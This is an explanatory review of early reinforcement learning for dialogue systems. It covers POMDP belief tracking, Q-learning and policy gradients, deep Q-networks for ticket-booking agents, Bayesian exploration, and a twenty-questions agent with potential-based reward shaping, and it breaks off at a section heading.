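# Early reinforcement learning for dialogue: deep Q-networks, chatbots and information-access agents

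## Dialogue as a decision problem, and the tools for learning it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Researchers have used it since the late 1990s to teach conversational systems what to say next, and between about 2015 and 2019 they combined it with deep neural networks. Some of the resulting systems helped users find something, such as a film or a restaurant, while others were chatbots with no particular task. Both kinds were meant to produce conversations that turned out well by the end, which individually plausible replies do not guarantee.

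Suppose a caller asks a film-search service for a comedy from the nineties. The system asks which actor the caller would like to see, and the caller says, "Jim Carrey." The system checks that it has the name right, the caller says yes, and the system suggests *Dumb and Dumber*. This dialogue has three turns, each made up of one utterance from the user and one from the system. The system has filled three slots (genre, decade and actor), which are the named pieces of information it needs for its search.

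A chain of components handles such a call, as Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) describe in their review of the field, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language-understanding component turns the text into a dialogue act, a symbolic summary such as inform(genre=comedy, decade=1990s). A state tracker adds this to the record of the conversation so far. The policy uses that record to choose the system's own dialogue act, here request(actor), and a generation component turns the act into a sentence. In conventional systems the policy was usually a flow chart that an engineer drew by hand. Reinforcement learning replaces the flow chart with a rule learned from experience.

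The right rule is not obvious, even for a call this simple. The system used a whole turn to check the actor's name. That turn was wasted if the recogniser had the name right, but it prevented a search for the wrong actor if the caller had actually said "Drew Carey".

### States, beliefs and rewards

The standard way to pose this problem is as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states s, each a summary of the conversation so far (which slots are full, say, and which the user has confirmed);
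- a set of actions a, usually dialogue acts;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), the number that the system receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

A common reward scheme gives 20 points for a successful conversation and subtracts one point per turn. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over the conversation, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is the discount factor. The objective is to maximize the expected return. Discounting can represent impatience or the chance that the user hangs up, which is 5% per turn when γ = 0.95. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything in the history that still matters.

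This assumes that the system knows what state it is in, and in a phone call it doesn't. Young and colleagues put the recognisers of their time at 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as cars and public places. The user's goal is also inside the user's head. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two things to deal with this: a set of observations o (what the recogniser and the understanding component put out) and the probability P(o | s, a) of each observation given the true state and the last action. The system then keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state that might be the true one. After each action a and new observation o, it updates the belief:

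b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over all the old states s, and η scales the new probabilities so they add up to one. The update works out which states the conversation could have moved to, then weights each one by how well it explains the new observation.

Suppose that after the first attempt at the name, the system assigns a 60% probability to Jim Carrey and 40% to Drew Carey. It asks whether the caller said Jim Carrey, and the recogniser, which tells yes from no correctly 90% of the time, outputs "yes". The caller's goal has not changed, so the sum drops out and only the weighting remains, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for Jim and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for Drew. Dividing 0.54 by the total of 0.58 gives a 93% probability for Jim Carrey.

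### Learning the value of actions

Was the check worth a turn? The Q-function answers this kind of question. Q(s, a) is the return that the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. It satisfies a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In the partially observable case, the belief b replaces s.

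Suppose the film call uses the reward scheme above with no discount, ends once the system suggests a film, and succeeds if the film has the right actor. At 60% belief, suggesting a Jim Carrey film at once has a Q-value of 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11. Checking first takes another turn but raises the chance of the right actor to 90%, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, and the system should check. At 97% belief, suggesting at once is better (18.4 against 17.4), because even a "no" from the recogniser is more likely to be a recognition error than a real no.

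If the transition probabilities are known, one can start from any guess at the Q-values and apply the Bellman equation over and over until the numbers settle. This is value iteration. Q-learning does without the probabilities. After each turn, in which the system took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in s′, it moves its estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

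Here α is a small step size, and the bracketed term is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The simplest version stores the Q-values in a table with one entry per state and action. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network and uses experience replay and target networks to keep training stable.

### Adjusting the policy directly

The other family of methods skips the values. The policy is itself a network, or some simpler formula, that gives every action a probability π(a | s; θ), where θ stands for its adjustable weights. The system samples an action from these probabilities, finishes the conversation, and changes θ to make the actions that preceded high returns more likely. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest such method. It estimates the direction in which the expected return J(θ) rises fastest:

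∇J(θ) ≈ average over sampled conversations of Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (Gₜ − C)

The sum runs over the turns t of a conversation. At turn t the system was in state sₜ and took action aₜ, and Gₜ is the return from that turn onwards. ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ that most increases whatever follows it. The baseline C is usually an estimate of the average return. The system then moves θ a small step in the resulting direction.

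The formula does not contain the transition probabilities, which are unknown. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the user's reactions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the user's reactions do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero.

The baseline C reduces noise in the gradient estimate. If a successful call earns 20 points less one per turn, a three-turn call returns 17 and a twelve-turn call returns 8. Without a baseline, both returns are positive, so learning makes every action in both calls more likely, including those that wasted turns. With a baseline of 12, the short call's actions get a weight of 5 and become more likely, while the long call's get a weight of −4 and become less likely. Subtracting C does not bias the estimate as long as C does not depend on the action. The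 action probabilities sum to one, so the terms that C adds cancel on average.

Value methods suit problems with few actions, because they have to compare all the actions to find the best one. This is easy with twenty dialogue acts but infeasible with every possible English sentence, whereas a policy-gradient method only has to sample an action. Q-learning can learn from conversations produced by another policy, including old logs, but REINFORCE in its basic form needs fresh conversations from the policy in training, and it needs many of them because its estimates are noisy. Value learners commonly explore by picking a random action a small fraction of the time. A policy that samples from its own probabilities tries promising alternatives more often than poor ones, which matters if the user is a real person.

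### Before deep learning

Levin and Pieraccini first proposed treating dialogue as a Markov decision process in 1997, according to Frampton and Lemon's survey, *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2009). They developed the idea fully with Eckert in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). They tested it on a flight information system that could ask an open question, ask about one slot, query the database, present the results, ask the caller to relax a constraint, or close the conversation. Its reward was a weighted sum of the length of the conversation, the number of records retrieved, a penalty for presenting too many of them, and success. The system practised on a user simulator, a program that plays the caller, and learned a sensible routine of asking for origin, destination and airline, querying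 the database, and then relaxing a constraint if the query returned nothing or adding one if it returned too much.

Several research groups had already written by hand much the same routine that Levin and colleagues' system learned. This match is encouraging as a proof of concept, but it is weak evidence that learning improves anything. Frampton and Lemon point out that Levin and colleagues did not compare the learned policy with any other, tested it on the same simulator they had used to train it, and never tested it with real users.

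Real users did talk to NJFun, a telephone service that Singh, Litman and colleagues built to tell callers about things to do in New Jersey (*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, 2002). It had three slots (activity, location and time of day). The designers fixed every decision that seemed obvious and left open only whether to ask for a slot with an open or a restrictive question, and whether to confirm the answer. Seven hand-picked features, such as the recogniser's confidence and the number of times the system had already asked, gave 62 states. The system chose between two actions in 42 of them, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, or about four trillion.

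The team first had 54 AT&T employees call a version that chose at random between the two options. This produced 311 conversations, each scored +1 if the system queried the database with exactly the right three values and −1 otherwise. The team then counted how often each action led from one state to another in the logs, and used value iteration on those counts to find the best policy. This policy opens with "How may I help you?", asks narrower questions if that fails, and confirms mainly when the recogniser's confidence is low, much as in the film example.

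Another 21 employees then held 124 conversations with the learned policy, and the share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). A more lenient measure, with partial credit for slots left open, did improve significantly. Callers' ratings did not change significantly. The 52% baseline came from choosing randomly among reasonable options, which is easier to beat than a good engineer's design. Singh and colleagues tried to address this by selecting the training calls that happened to follow one of five standard hand-designed policies. The learned policy outperformed all five, but each comparison was based on 15 calls or fewer, and its lead over the best of the five (open questions, always confirm) was not significant.

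NJFun treated the recogniser's best guess as fact, with a confidence score attached. Over the following decade, Steve Young's group at Cambridge University built systems that kept a full belief state instead. Even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion states, which is too many to compute the exact belief update, let alone the best policy. *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, by Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, dealt with this by grouping similar states into partitions and giving the policy only a short summary of the belief. In the group's simulations, hand-written and belief-based systems performed equally well when recognition was good, but the belief-based ones did better as errors increased. Belief-based systems also did better at higher error rates in public trials on a Pittsburgh bus-information line, although the older hand-coded system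 was slightly better at low error rates.

These policies needed around 100,000 practice conversations, so they too had to learn from simulators. Gaussian processes sharply reduced that number. A Gaussian process assumes that the Q-function is smooth, so a reward observed in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. It also gives each estimate an uncertainty. The system samples a Q-value for each action from the distribution defined by its estimate and uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest sample. It soon stops choosing clearly bad actions, so callers encounter fewer of them.

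In a 2011 trial with paid callers, described in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues started from a random policy. After 680 calls, they found no significant difference between its success rate and that of a policy trained on a simulator. Performance then fluctuated as learning continued, and the team attributed this partly to callers who reported success when the task had failed. Two years later, in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues let the system learn only from calls where the caller's verdict agreed with an automatic check. A policy trained on 1,000 real conversations succeeded 96.8% of the time. Policies trained on 10,000 and 100,000 simulated conversations succeeded 93.5% and 91.2% of the time, so the extra simulated training seems,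 if anything, to have lowered the success rate.

By 2013 a system could learn a good policy from a practical number of calls with real people, but people still had to specify its features, its actions and what counted as success. Designers specified all 16 of the 2013 system's summary actions and all 129 features it used to choose among them. If the NJFun team had used a richer state, 311 calls would have been too few to fill in the counts.

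Tim Paek of Microsoft Research set out the practical objections in a 2006 position paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Designers almost always chose the reward by intuition, he wrote, although the system's behaviour is very sensitive to it. Adding one variable to the state means relearning the whole policy. And when a customer complains about one odd response, a developer can fix that response in a flow chart, but with a learned policy may have to alter the reward, the states or the discount without knowing whether the change will work. Neural networks offered a solution to some of these problems, since they can learn their own features from raw input, but designers still have to choose the reward.

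### The sequence-to-sequence chatbot

Meanwhile, a different kind of system had appeared, with no slots, dialogue acts or policy in the usual sense. This was the sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network with two parts. The encoder reads a text word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers. The decoder starts from those numbers and writes another text one word at a time, at each step giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Researchers at Google introduced the design for translation in 2014. Within a year they had trained it on film subtitles and help-desk chats, with one person's line as the input and the next person's line as the output.

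Training is a matter of likelihood. For a message x and the reply y that a human actually gave, made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the training procedure adjusts the network to increase

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

that is, the log-probability of each word of the human reply, given the message and the words before it. This needs no annotation at all, only a great deal of conversation, and the replies are usually grammatical. They are also very often "I don't know".

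A model that picks the likeliest reply often produces "I don't know", mostly because more specific answers are split among many different sentences. A thousand people asked what they did last night would give close to a thousand different answers. If 2% of them said "I don't know" and no other exact sentence accounted for more than 0.2%, a model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would rate "I don't know" at least ten times as likely as any other reply, even though 98% of people said something else. The same happens with many other messages, because "I don't know" is a passable reply to nearly all of them. Sampling replies at random instead of taking the likeliest restores some variety, but it also produces replies that don't fit.

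The likelihood objective also doesn't account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. It scores each reply only against the one a person gave, so "I don't know" can score well even if it leaves the other person with nothing to say.

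## Deep Q-learning over a fixed list of dialogue acts

NJFun could learn from simple counts because its designers had reduced every phone call to 62 states. A deep Q-network does not need such a small set of states, because its neural network generalizes from one conversation to similar ones. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their network played Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games. Dialogue researchers adopted the algorithm almost unchanged, replacing the pixels with a description of the conversation and the joystick moves with dialogue acts.

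### Training the network

The input is a fixed-length list of numbers. In the film-search call, one number might record whether the system knows the actor yet, another how many films in the database still match, and a third how many turns have gone by. The numbers pass through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, where each unit gives the predicted Q-value of one dialogue act. Some earlier designs took a state and one action as input and returned a single value, so they had to run the network once for every action. With one output per act, a single run gives all the Q-values, but somebody has to fix the list of acts before training begins.

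Training repeats these steps:

1. The system chooses an act. With a small probability ε it picks one at random, and otherwise it takes the act with the highest Q-value (ε-greedy exploration).
2. It receives a reward r and the user's reply, which together with the act leads to a new state s′.
3. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory of several thousand recent transitions.
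4. It draws a random batch from the buffer, often 32 transitions, and computes a target y for each.
5. It adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error between the targets and its own estimates.

The target comes from the Bellman equation, and the loss L is the average squared error over the batch:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

L(θ) = average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here θ⁻ denotes the weights of the target network, an older copy of the network that the training program updates only occasionally. If this act ended the conversation, there is no next state and the target is just r.

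Suppose the system asks for the actor. The reward for the turn is r = −1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the target network's highest Q-value in the next state is 20. The target is then −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. The network's current estimate for request(actor) is 12, so the error is 5 and the squared error is 25. The update moves the estimate only part of the way to 17, because the step is small and the rest of the batch also affects the same weights. The other acts contribute no error, since the system did not try them in this transition, but their estimates can still shift because they share the hidden layers.

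Because the weights are shared, raising the estimate for one state tends to raise the estimates for similar states, and the next state in a conversation is usually very similar. The target then rises too, and repeated updates toward it can make the values diverge. Keeping the target network fixed between copies weakens this feedback loop. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, credit the target network and the replay buffer with dramatic improvements in performance.

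Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for the buffer. First, the network can use each transition many times. Second, a random batch mixes turns from different conversations, whereas consecutive turns are so alike that they teach the network little more than one of them would. Third, the buffer averages over past versions of the policy. Without it, a system that currently favours asking about the genre would train almost entirely on conversations about genre, and could get stuck there. The buffer is useful only because Q-learning can learn from acts that another policy chose, since many of the stored acts are ones the current network would no longer choose.

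### Choosing acts from raw words

Someone still has to decide which numbers describe the conversation. Cuayáhuitl (2016), in *SimpleDS*, tried to avoid that work by dropping the language-understanding component and giving the network the words themselves. SimpleDS is a restaurant-search system with up to 100 input features, one for each word in its vocabulary. A word from the system's last utterance counts as 1. A word from the user's reply gets the recogniser's confidence in it, so "mexican" might enter as 0.78. Everything else is 0. The input covers only the latest exchange, so the network can see a price range from three turns back only if the system has just repeated it. (Other researchers gave the Q-network a recurrent memory to deal with this.)

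The SimpleDS network has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and 35 outputs, one for each dialogue act, which makes only about 7,000 weights. Most of the acts are variations on a few moves. The three slots (food, price and area) can be combined in seven ways, and SimpleDS has an explicit confirmation, an implicit confirmation and an apology for each combination, or 21 acts in total. Under the same scheme, a fourth slot would allow 15 combinations and require 45 such acts. The other 14 acts are nine requests, two greetings or farewells, one for looking up restaurants and two for presenting the result.

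An untrained network chooses badly among 35 acts, and may say goodbye before it has offered a restaurant. Cuayáhuitl therefore used a few example dialogues to train a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each act is in a given state. Naive Bayes is a simple statistical model that treats each word as separate evidence. The system keeps the acts with a probability above 1% and adds any requests, apologies and confirmations that make sense at that point. This leaves four or five acts per state for Q-learning to compare.

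The reward after each turn is

R = 0.5 · CR + 0.5 · DR − 0.1

where CR is the share of the slots that the user has confirmed, and DR is the classifier's probability for the act that the system took. If the user has confirmed two slots out of three and the classifier gives the act a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.33 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.53. The fixed deduction discourages long conversations.

SimpleDS learned over 3,000 simulated dialogues, and its average reward rose. The rise is hard to interpret because the classifier both narrows the choice of acts and supplies half of the positive reward, so the network can do well partly by choosing acts the classifier rates highly. The discount factor of 0.7 also makes the system rather short-sighted, since a reward five turns ahead counts for only 17% of its value. The recognition errors were artificial, with confidence scores drawn at random. Cuayáhuitl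 showed a sensible sample conversation but left human evaluation and comparisons with other designs to later work. SimpleDS is good evidence that a small DQN can learn to choose plausible acts from noisy words, but it gives no evidence that the result is better than a flow chart.

### Booking film tickets

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), at Microsoft Research and National Taiwan University, ran a stronger test in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*. Their agent books film tickets and answers questions along the way, such as which theatres are showing the film. They kept the language-understanding component, which works with 11 types of dialogue act and 29 slots. The DQN's input combines the latest user act, the system's own last act, the database results, the turn count and the conversation history. The network chooses an act without values, such as inform(starttime), and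 another component fills in a time from the database.

A conversation succeeds only if the agent books tickets that meet all the user's constraints and answers all the user's questions before the turn limit. Li and colleagues trained the agent on a user simulator. They gave it a warm start by filling the replay buffer with conversations by a rule-based agent, so the network first learned from a policy that sometimes succeeds. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) explains that the buffer keeps accumulating conversations until the DQN succeeds 30% of the time, roughly the success rate of a rule-based agent. The training program then empties the buffer and refills it with the DQN's own conversations, and does so again whenever the current network outperforms the older copy. Emptying the buffer helps because a small network fits best whatever fills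 its buffer, and fitting states that only a bad policy visits is of little use.

Li and colleagues then corrupted the user's acts at different rates to imitate errors in language understanding. With no errors, the DQN agent completed 90% of its simulated conversations and the rule-based agent 41%. At a 10% error rate the figures were 79% and 21%, and at 20% they were 76% and 12%.

The rule-based agent is a weak baseline, though. It asks for the film, time, city, date, theatre and number of tickets in a fixed order, whatever the user has already said. In one sample conversation, the user asks for tickets to *Zoolander 2*, and the agent replies, "What movie are you interested in?" In another, the user asks for the theatre and start time, but the agent books tickets without providing either, which counts as a failure. The DQN agent answers both questions. So part of the DQN agent's lead comes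 from having acts that the rule-based agent lacks, and a competent engineer could have written a much better set of rules. The agents' robustness to errors is more informative. At a 20% error rate, the DQN agent kept more than four fifths of its success rate, while the rule-based agent kept less than a third.

The kind of error also mattered. Mistaking one type of act for another, such as a statement for a question, did little harm. Slot errors did more, and a wrong value in the right slot did the most. Li and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a wrong act type often looks odd in context, so the agent can ask for confirmation, but a wrong film title looks like a right one and leads the agent to book the wrong ticket. The agent learned to double-check some information, which made conversations slightly longer.

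Eight people from the researchers' own institutions also held 110 conversations with the two agents, each with an assigned goal. The DQN agent had a significantly higher success rate and better ratings. This supports the use of the simulator, but colleagues with assigned goals are easier to serve than customers, and the baseline was the same rule-based agent.

### Finding the first success

The warm start was important. *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2017) used the same film-ticket task with 39 acts. A few were general, such as greeting and thanking, and each slot had two, one to request its value and one to state it. The agent earned 40 points for a successful booking, lost 10 for a failure, and lost 1 for every turn.

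Suppose a booking needs six particular requests, in any order, and then the booking act. A system that picks uniformly from 39 acts would manage this within 20 turns about once in 8,000 conversations. In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, a randomly exploring learner never succeeded in thousands of conversations, so it never received the 40 points for success. In its experience, every conversation fails and every turn loses a point, so the best policy appears to be to fail as quickly as possible. In Atari games, by contrast, pressing buttons at random usually scores points eventually.

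Lipton and colleagues' first remedy was to pre-fill the replay buffer, which they call replay buffer spiking. They wrote a simple rule-based agent that succeeded 18.3% of the time and put 100 of its conversations in the buffer, so that about 18 of them would contain a booking. The network learns from these that the last act before a successful booking is worth about 40 points, whereas in imitation it would learn to copy the agent's acts. Further updates then pass that value back one turn at a time. The replay buffer helps because it lets the network use a rare experience in more than one update, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) points out.

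None of the methods that Lipton and colleagues tested succeeded even once without the pre-filled buffer, but a single successful conversation in it could be enough to start learning. An agent with 1,000 conversations in the buffer learned quickly but ended up worse than one with 100. Lipton and colleagues suggested discarding the pre-filled conversations once the agent reached a certain level of performance, as the film-ticket agent's training did.

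The second remedy was a better way to explore. An ε-greedy system explores at random, so it is as likely to try an act that its data suggest is useless as one it has no data on. Gašić and colleagues had solved this with Gaussian processes, which attach an uncertainty to each Q-value, but Lipton and colleagues could not get them to work with 268 input features because memory use grew quadratically and became unmanageable by the tenth round of training.

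They put the uncertainty in the network's weights instead. In an ordinary network each weight is a number. In their Bayes-by-Backprop Q-network (BBQN), each weight is a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts both to minimise

KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E[log P(D | w)]

Here q is the current distribution over the weights w, and p is the prior, which the designer chose at the start. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p. The second term is the expected log-probability of the training targets D, given weights drawn from q. With little data, the first term dominates and the weights stay uncertain. As conversations accumulate, the second term outweighs it and q moves towards weights that predict the targets well.

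To choose an act, the system draws one complete set of weights from q, computes the Q-values with it and takes the act with the highest value. This is Thompson sampling, which the Gaussian-process systems had also used. Suppose one act has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 9 with a standard deviation of 4. If the estimates are independent, the second act gets the higher value in about 40% of draws, so the system tries it often and soon learns its real value. An act at 2 with a standard deviation of 1 is almost never chosen. For the training targets, Lipton and colleagues could also draw weights at random, but using the means took less computation and avoided adding noise to the targets early in training.

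They compared BBQN with plain DQN and with several other ways of exploring. Boltzmann exploration chooses acts with higher Q-values more often. Bootstrapping trains ten sets of outputs on different samples of the data and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. VIME, a curiosity method, gives an extra reward for surprising transitions. In one test all the slots were available from the start, and in the other the system began with the essential slots and got a new one every ten rounds. Every method had the pre-filled buffer. The table gives the trained agents' success rates over 10,000 simulated dialogues, averaged over five runs.

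| Method | All slots from the start | Slots added over time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, ε-greedy | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| DQN, Boltzmann | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| DQN, bootstrapping | 25.2% | 31.7% |
| DQN with VIME bonus, targets from means | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| BBQN, targets from means | 50.3% | 68.5% |
| BBQN with VIME bonus, sampled targets | 49.4% | 71.2% |

BBQN nearly doubled the success rate of plain DQN in both tests. Adding some uniformly random exploration to BBQN didn't improve it further. BBQN also did significantly better than DQN on the full task in 398 conversations with people from the researchers' institutions. On the growing task, the BBQN and DQN agents from before any slots were added both had success rates of about 45% in simulation, and there was no difference between them with real users either. Once slots were added, BBQN was clearly ahead.

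The low scores of plain DQN are still puzzling, because Li and colleagues' plain DQN reached 76% on much the same task, even with 20% errors. The experiments differ in several ways, so the scores are not directly comparable, but emptying the buffer may explain part of the gap. If so, BBQN's advantage over a well-tuned DQN would be smaller than it appears in the table.

Exploration remains a weak point of this design. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy*, still treat deep reinforcement learning as the main way to train dialogue policies, with DQN as a common choice, but object that BBQN depends heavily on its prior. They instead keep a small population of networks with randomly mutated weights alongside the DQN. All the networks, including the DQN, hold conversations, and the DQN learns from a buffer that combines them. Whenever any network sets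 a new record for total reward, the training program copies it into the population, so that later mutations start from a good policy. On film-ticket booking, this raised the success rate after 500 rounds from 76.7% to 85.5%, although it was behind plain DQN after the first 50. The gains were larger on restaurant bookings (from 58% to 79%) and taxi bookings (from 67% to 82%). GPT-4, now several generations old, completed 41.6% of the film bookings when prompted to choose the acts with no training on the task.

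### Adding slots and domains

A DQN suits film booking, where it has only 39 acts to compare and can reuse old conversations, but it suits a service that keeps growing much less well. Each new slot adds at least two acts, and each act needs its own output unit, which starts untrained. Lipton and colleagues could add input features without disturbing what the network had learned by giving the new weights a value of zero (or, in BBQN, a mean of zero). But the network could not learn when to use a new act from conversations that took place before the act existed.

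A new domain changes most of the list of dialogue acts. In the *Microsoft Dialogue Challenge* (2018), a research competition, the film task had 29 slots, the restaurant task 30 and the taxi task 19. A network that has learned when to ask for a film title has no output for asking where a taxi should pick someone up.

Putting all the acts into one larger network does not necessarily help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Cuayáhuitl, Yu and colleagues, 2016) extended SimpleDS to hotels, which brought the list to 69 acts. A single DQN failed to improve over about 8,700 simulated dialogues, even though a classifier again narrowed its choices. Separate DQNs for restaurants, hotels and general conversation did learn, and training took 6.2 hours instead of 28.6. This design needs another component to select the network for each domain, and a trained version picked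 the right domain 87.5% of the time with simulated users. The researchers had not yet tested the system with real users.

Some of what a policy learns in one domain can be reused in another. Restaurants and hotels both have a price range and an area, for example, and asking for either is much the same in both domains. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe systems that match the slots and acts of two domains and start the new policy with the old weights for the ones they share. Matching is easy if both domains use the same names, but often they don't, and later methods had to learn which slots and acts correspond. The new policy still has to learn from scratch any act that has no counterpart in the old domain.

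## Learning to track the conversation and query a database: the twenty-questions agent

The film-ticket DQN chose what to say, while other components interpreted the user's words and searched the database. In *Towards End-to-End Learning for Dialog State Tracking and Management*, Zhao and Eskenazi (2016) gave those jobs to the Q-network as well. Their agent plays twenty questions, asking yes-or-no questions about a famous person the user has in mind until it is ready to guess. It takes in the answers as raw text and edits its own database query, and it can learn to do both from little more than whether it wins.

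Zhao and Eskenazi, both at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the usual chain of components for two reasons. First, developers often learn only that a conversation failed. The system may have misunderstood a word, recorded it wrongly or asked a useless question, and because each component passes its errors on to the next, developers have to check the components one by one to find the cause. Second, a policy adapts to the particular mistakes of the tracker it trained with, so a team that improves the tracker may have to retrain the policy too.

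### One network for listening, searching and asking

The agent is a deep recurrent Q-network, which is a DQN with a memory. Hausknecht and Stone introduced the design in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015). They replaced one layer of the Atari network with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next, and tested it on a version of Pong that blanks the screen half the time. The network received one screen at a time, and a single screen doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. It still played well, so its memory must have combined information from several screens. It did not systematically outperform an ordinary DQN that received the last several screens at once, but it coped better when screens began to go missing only after training. A memory is useful in a conversation because nobody has to decide in advance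 how many exchanges to keep.

At each step, the twenty-questions network receives its own last action, the pairs of adjacent words in the user's reply, and the number of people in the database who match the current query. The LSTM layer combines these with what it has kept from earlier steps. Two output heads then score the possible actions:

- The verbal head has 32 Q-values, one for each of 31 questions and one for making a guess.
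- The query head has three Q-values, for recording the answer to the latest question as yes, no or unknown.

The query is a form with one slot per question, and every slot starts as unknown. Suppose the agent has asked whether the person is an artist, and the user replies, "He is not an artist." A mask, which blocks some actions, now allows only the three edits. The agent picks "no", and the database returns the people who fit the revised form. The mask then allows only verbal actions, so the agent asks another question or guesses someone from the list. The game needs only one query head because all its slots take the same three values. A service with more varied slots would need a head for each.

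Zhao and Eskenazi treat the LSTM layer's output, a list of 256 numbers with no assigned meanings, as an approximation of the belief state. They checked whether it contained information the policy needs, such as the number of guesses the agent has already made, which matters because the tenth guess ends the game. A linear formula applied to this output predicted that number very poorly after 20,000 steps of training (r² = 0.05, where 1 would be perfect) but fairly well after 100,000 (r² = 0.77), although nobody had labelled the guesses for the network.

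Treating each edit as an action with a Q-value also lets the agent weigh mistakes by their consequences. Zhao and Eskenazi give the example of an email assistant that must decide whether the user wants to send, edit or delete a message. If the right answer is "send", an ordinary classifier learns that "edit" and "delete" are equally wrong. A Q-value also reflects what happens afterwards, so wrongly deleting a message gets a much lower value than wrongly opening it for editing.

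### Rewarding a shorter list

The agent earns 30 points for a correct guess, loses 30 if it loses the game, and loses 5 for each wrong guess, so it may go through dozens of steps with no reward. The database can provide feedback during those steps, since a shorter list of matching people usually means progress.

Rewards for progress can go wrong, however. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

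F(s, a, s′) = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping. Over a conversation of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀ · φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If all final states have a potential of zero, only −φ(s₀) is left. That number depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does, so the best policy is the same as before, and shaping affects only how quickly the agent finds it. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy, unless one can assume more about the problem.

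Zhao and Eskenazi set the potential to

φ(s) = 2 · (1 − d/100)

where d is the number of people, out of 100, who match the query. If nobody matches, the agent has probably recorded something wrongly, and the potential is zero. With γ = 0.99, an edit that narrows 40 candidates to 10 raises the potential from 1.2 to 1.8 and earns 0.99 × 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.582. An edit that leaves all 40 in place earns 0.99 × 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.012, and one that takes the list from 10 people to none earns −1.8.

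Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the guarantee requires final states to have zero potential. Zhao and Eskenazi's formula does not meet this condition, because a game that ends with a correct guess still has at least one person on the list and so a potential of up to 1.98. This probably did little harm, since winning and losing differ by 60 points.

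### Adding labels and synthetic experience

Even with shaping, the agent learns slowly at first because it can hardly win until it records answers correctly, and the large reward comes only at the end of the game. Zhao and Eskenazi therefore built a hybrid version that also learns from tracking labels, which give the true meaning of each reply. The hybrid agent earns an extra point whenever its edit matches the label.

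The hybrid also gets extra training data from the database. After each reply, the training program can query the database to work out where each of the three edits would have led, then store all three transitions in the replay buffer. It can't do the same for questions, because it has no way to determine how a user would have answered a different one. This is close to Dyna, a method from 1990 in which a program learns a model of its environment and practises on that. The hybrid doesn't need to learn a model of the edits' effects because it can run the query.

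The extra point for a correct label is not a difference in potentials, so the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved does not apply to it. Because of the extra point, the hybrid agent's total reward also cannot be compared with the other agents', so Zhao and Eskenazi compared win rates and game lengths instead.

### Why the worse tracker won

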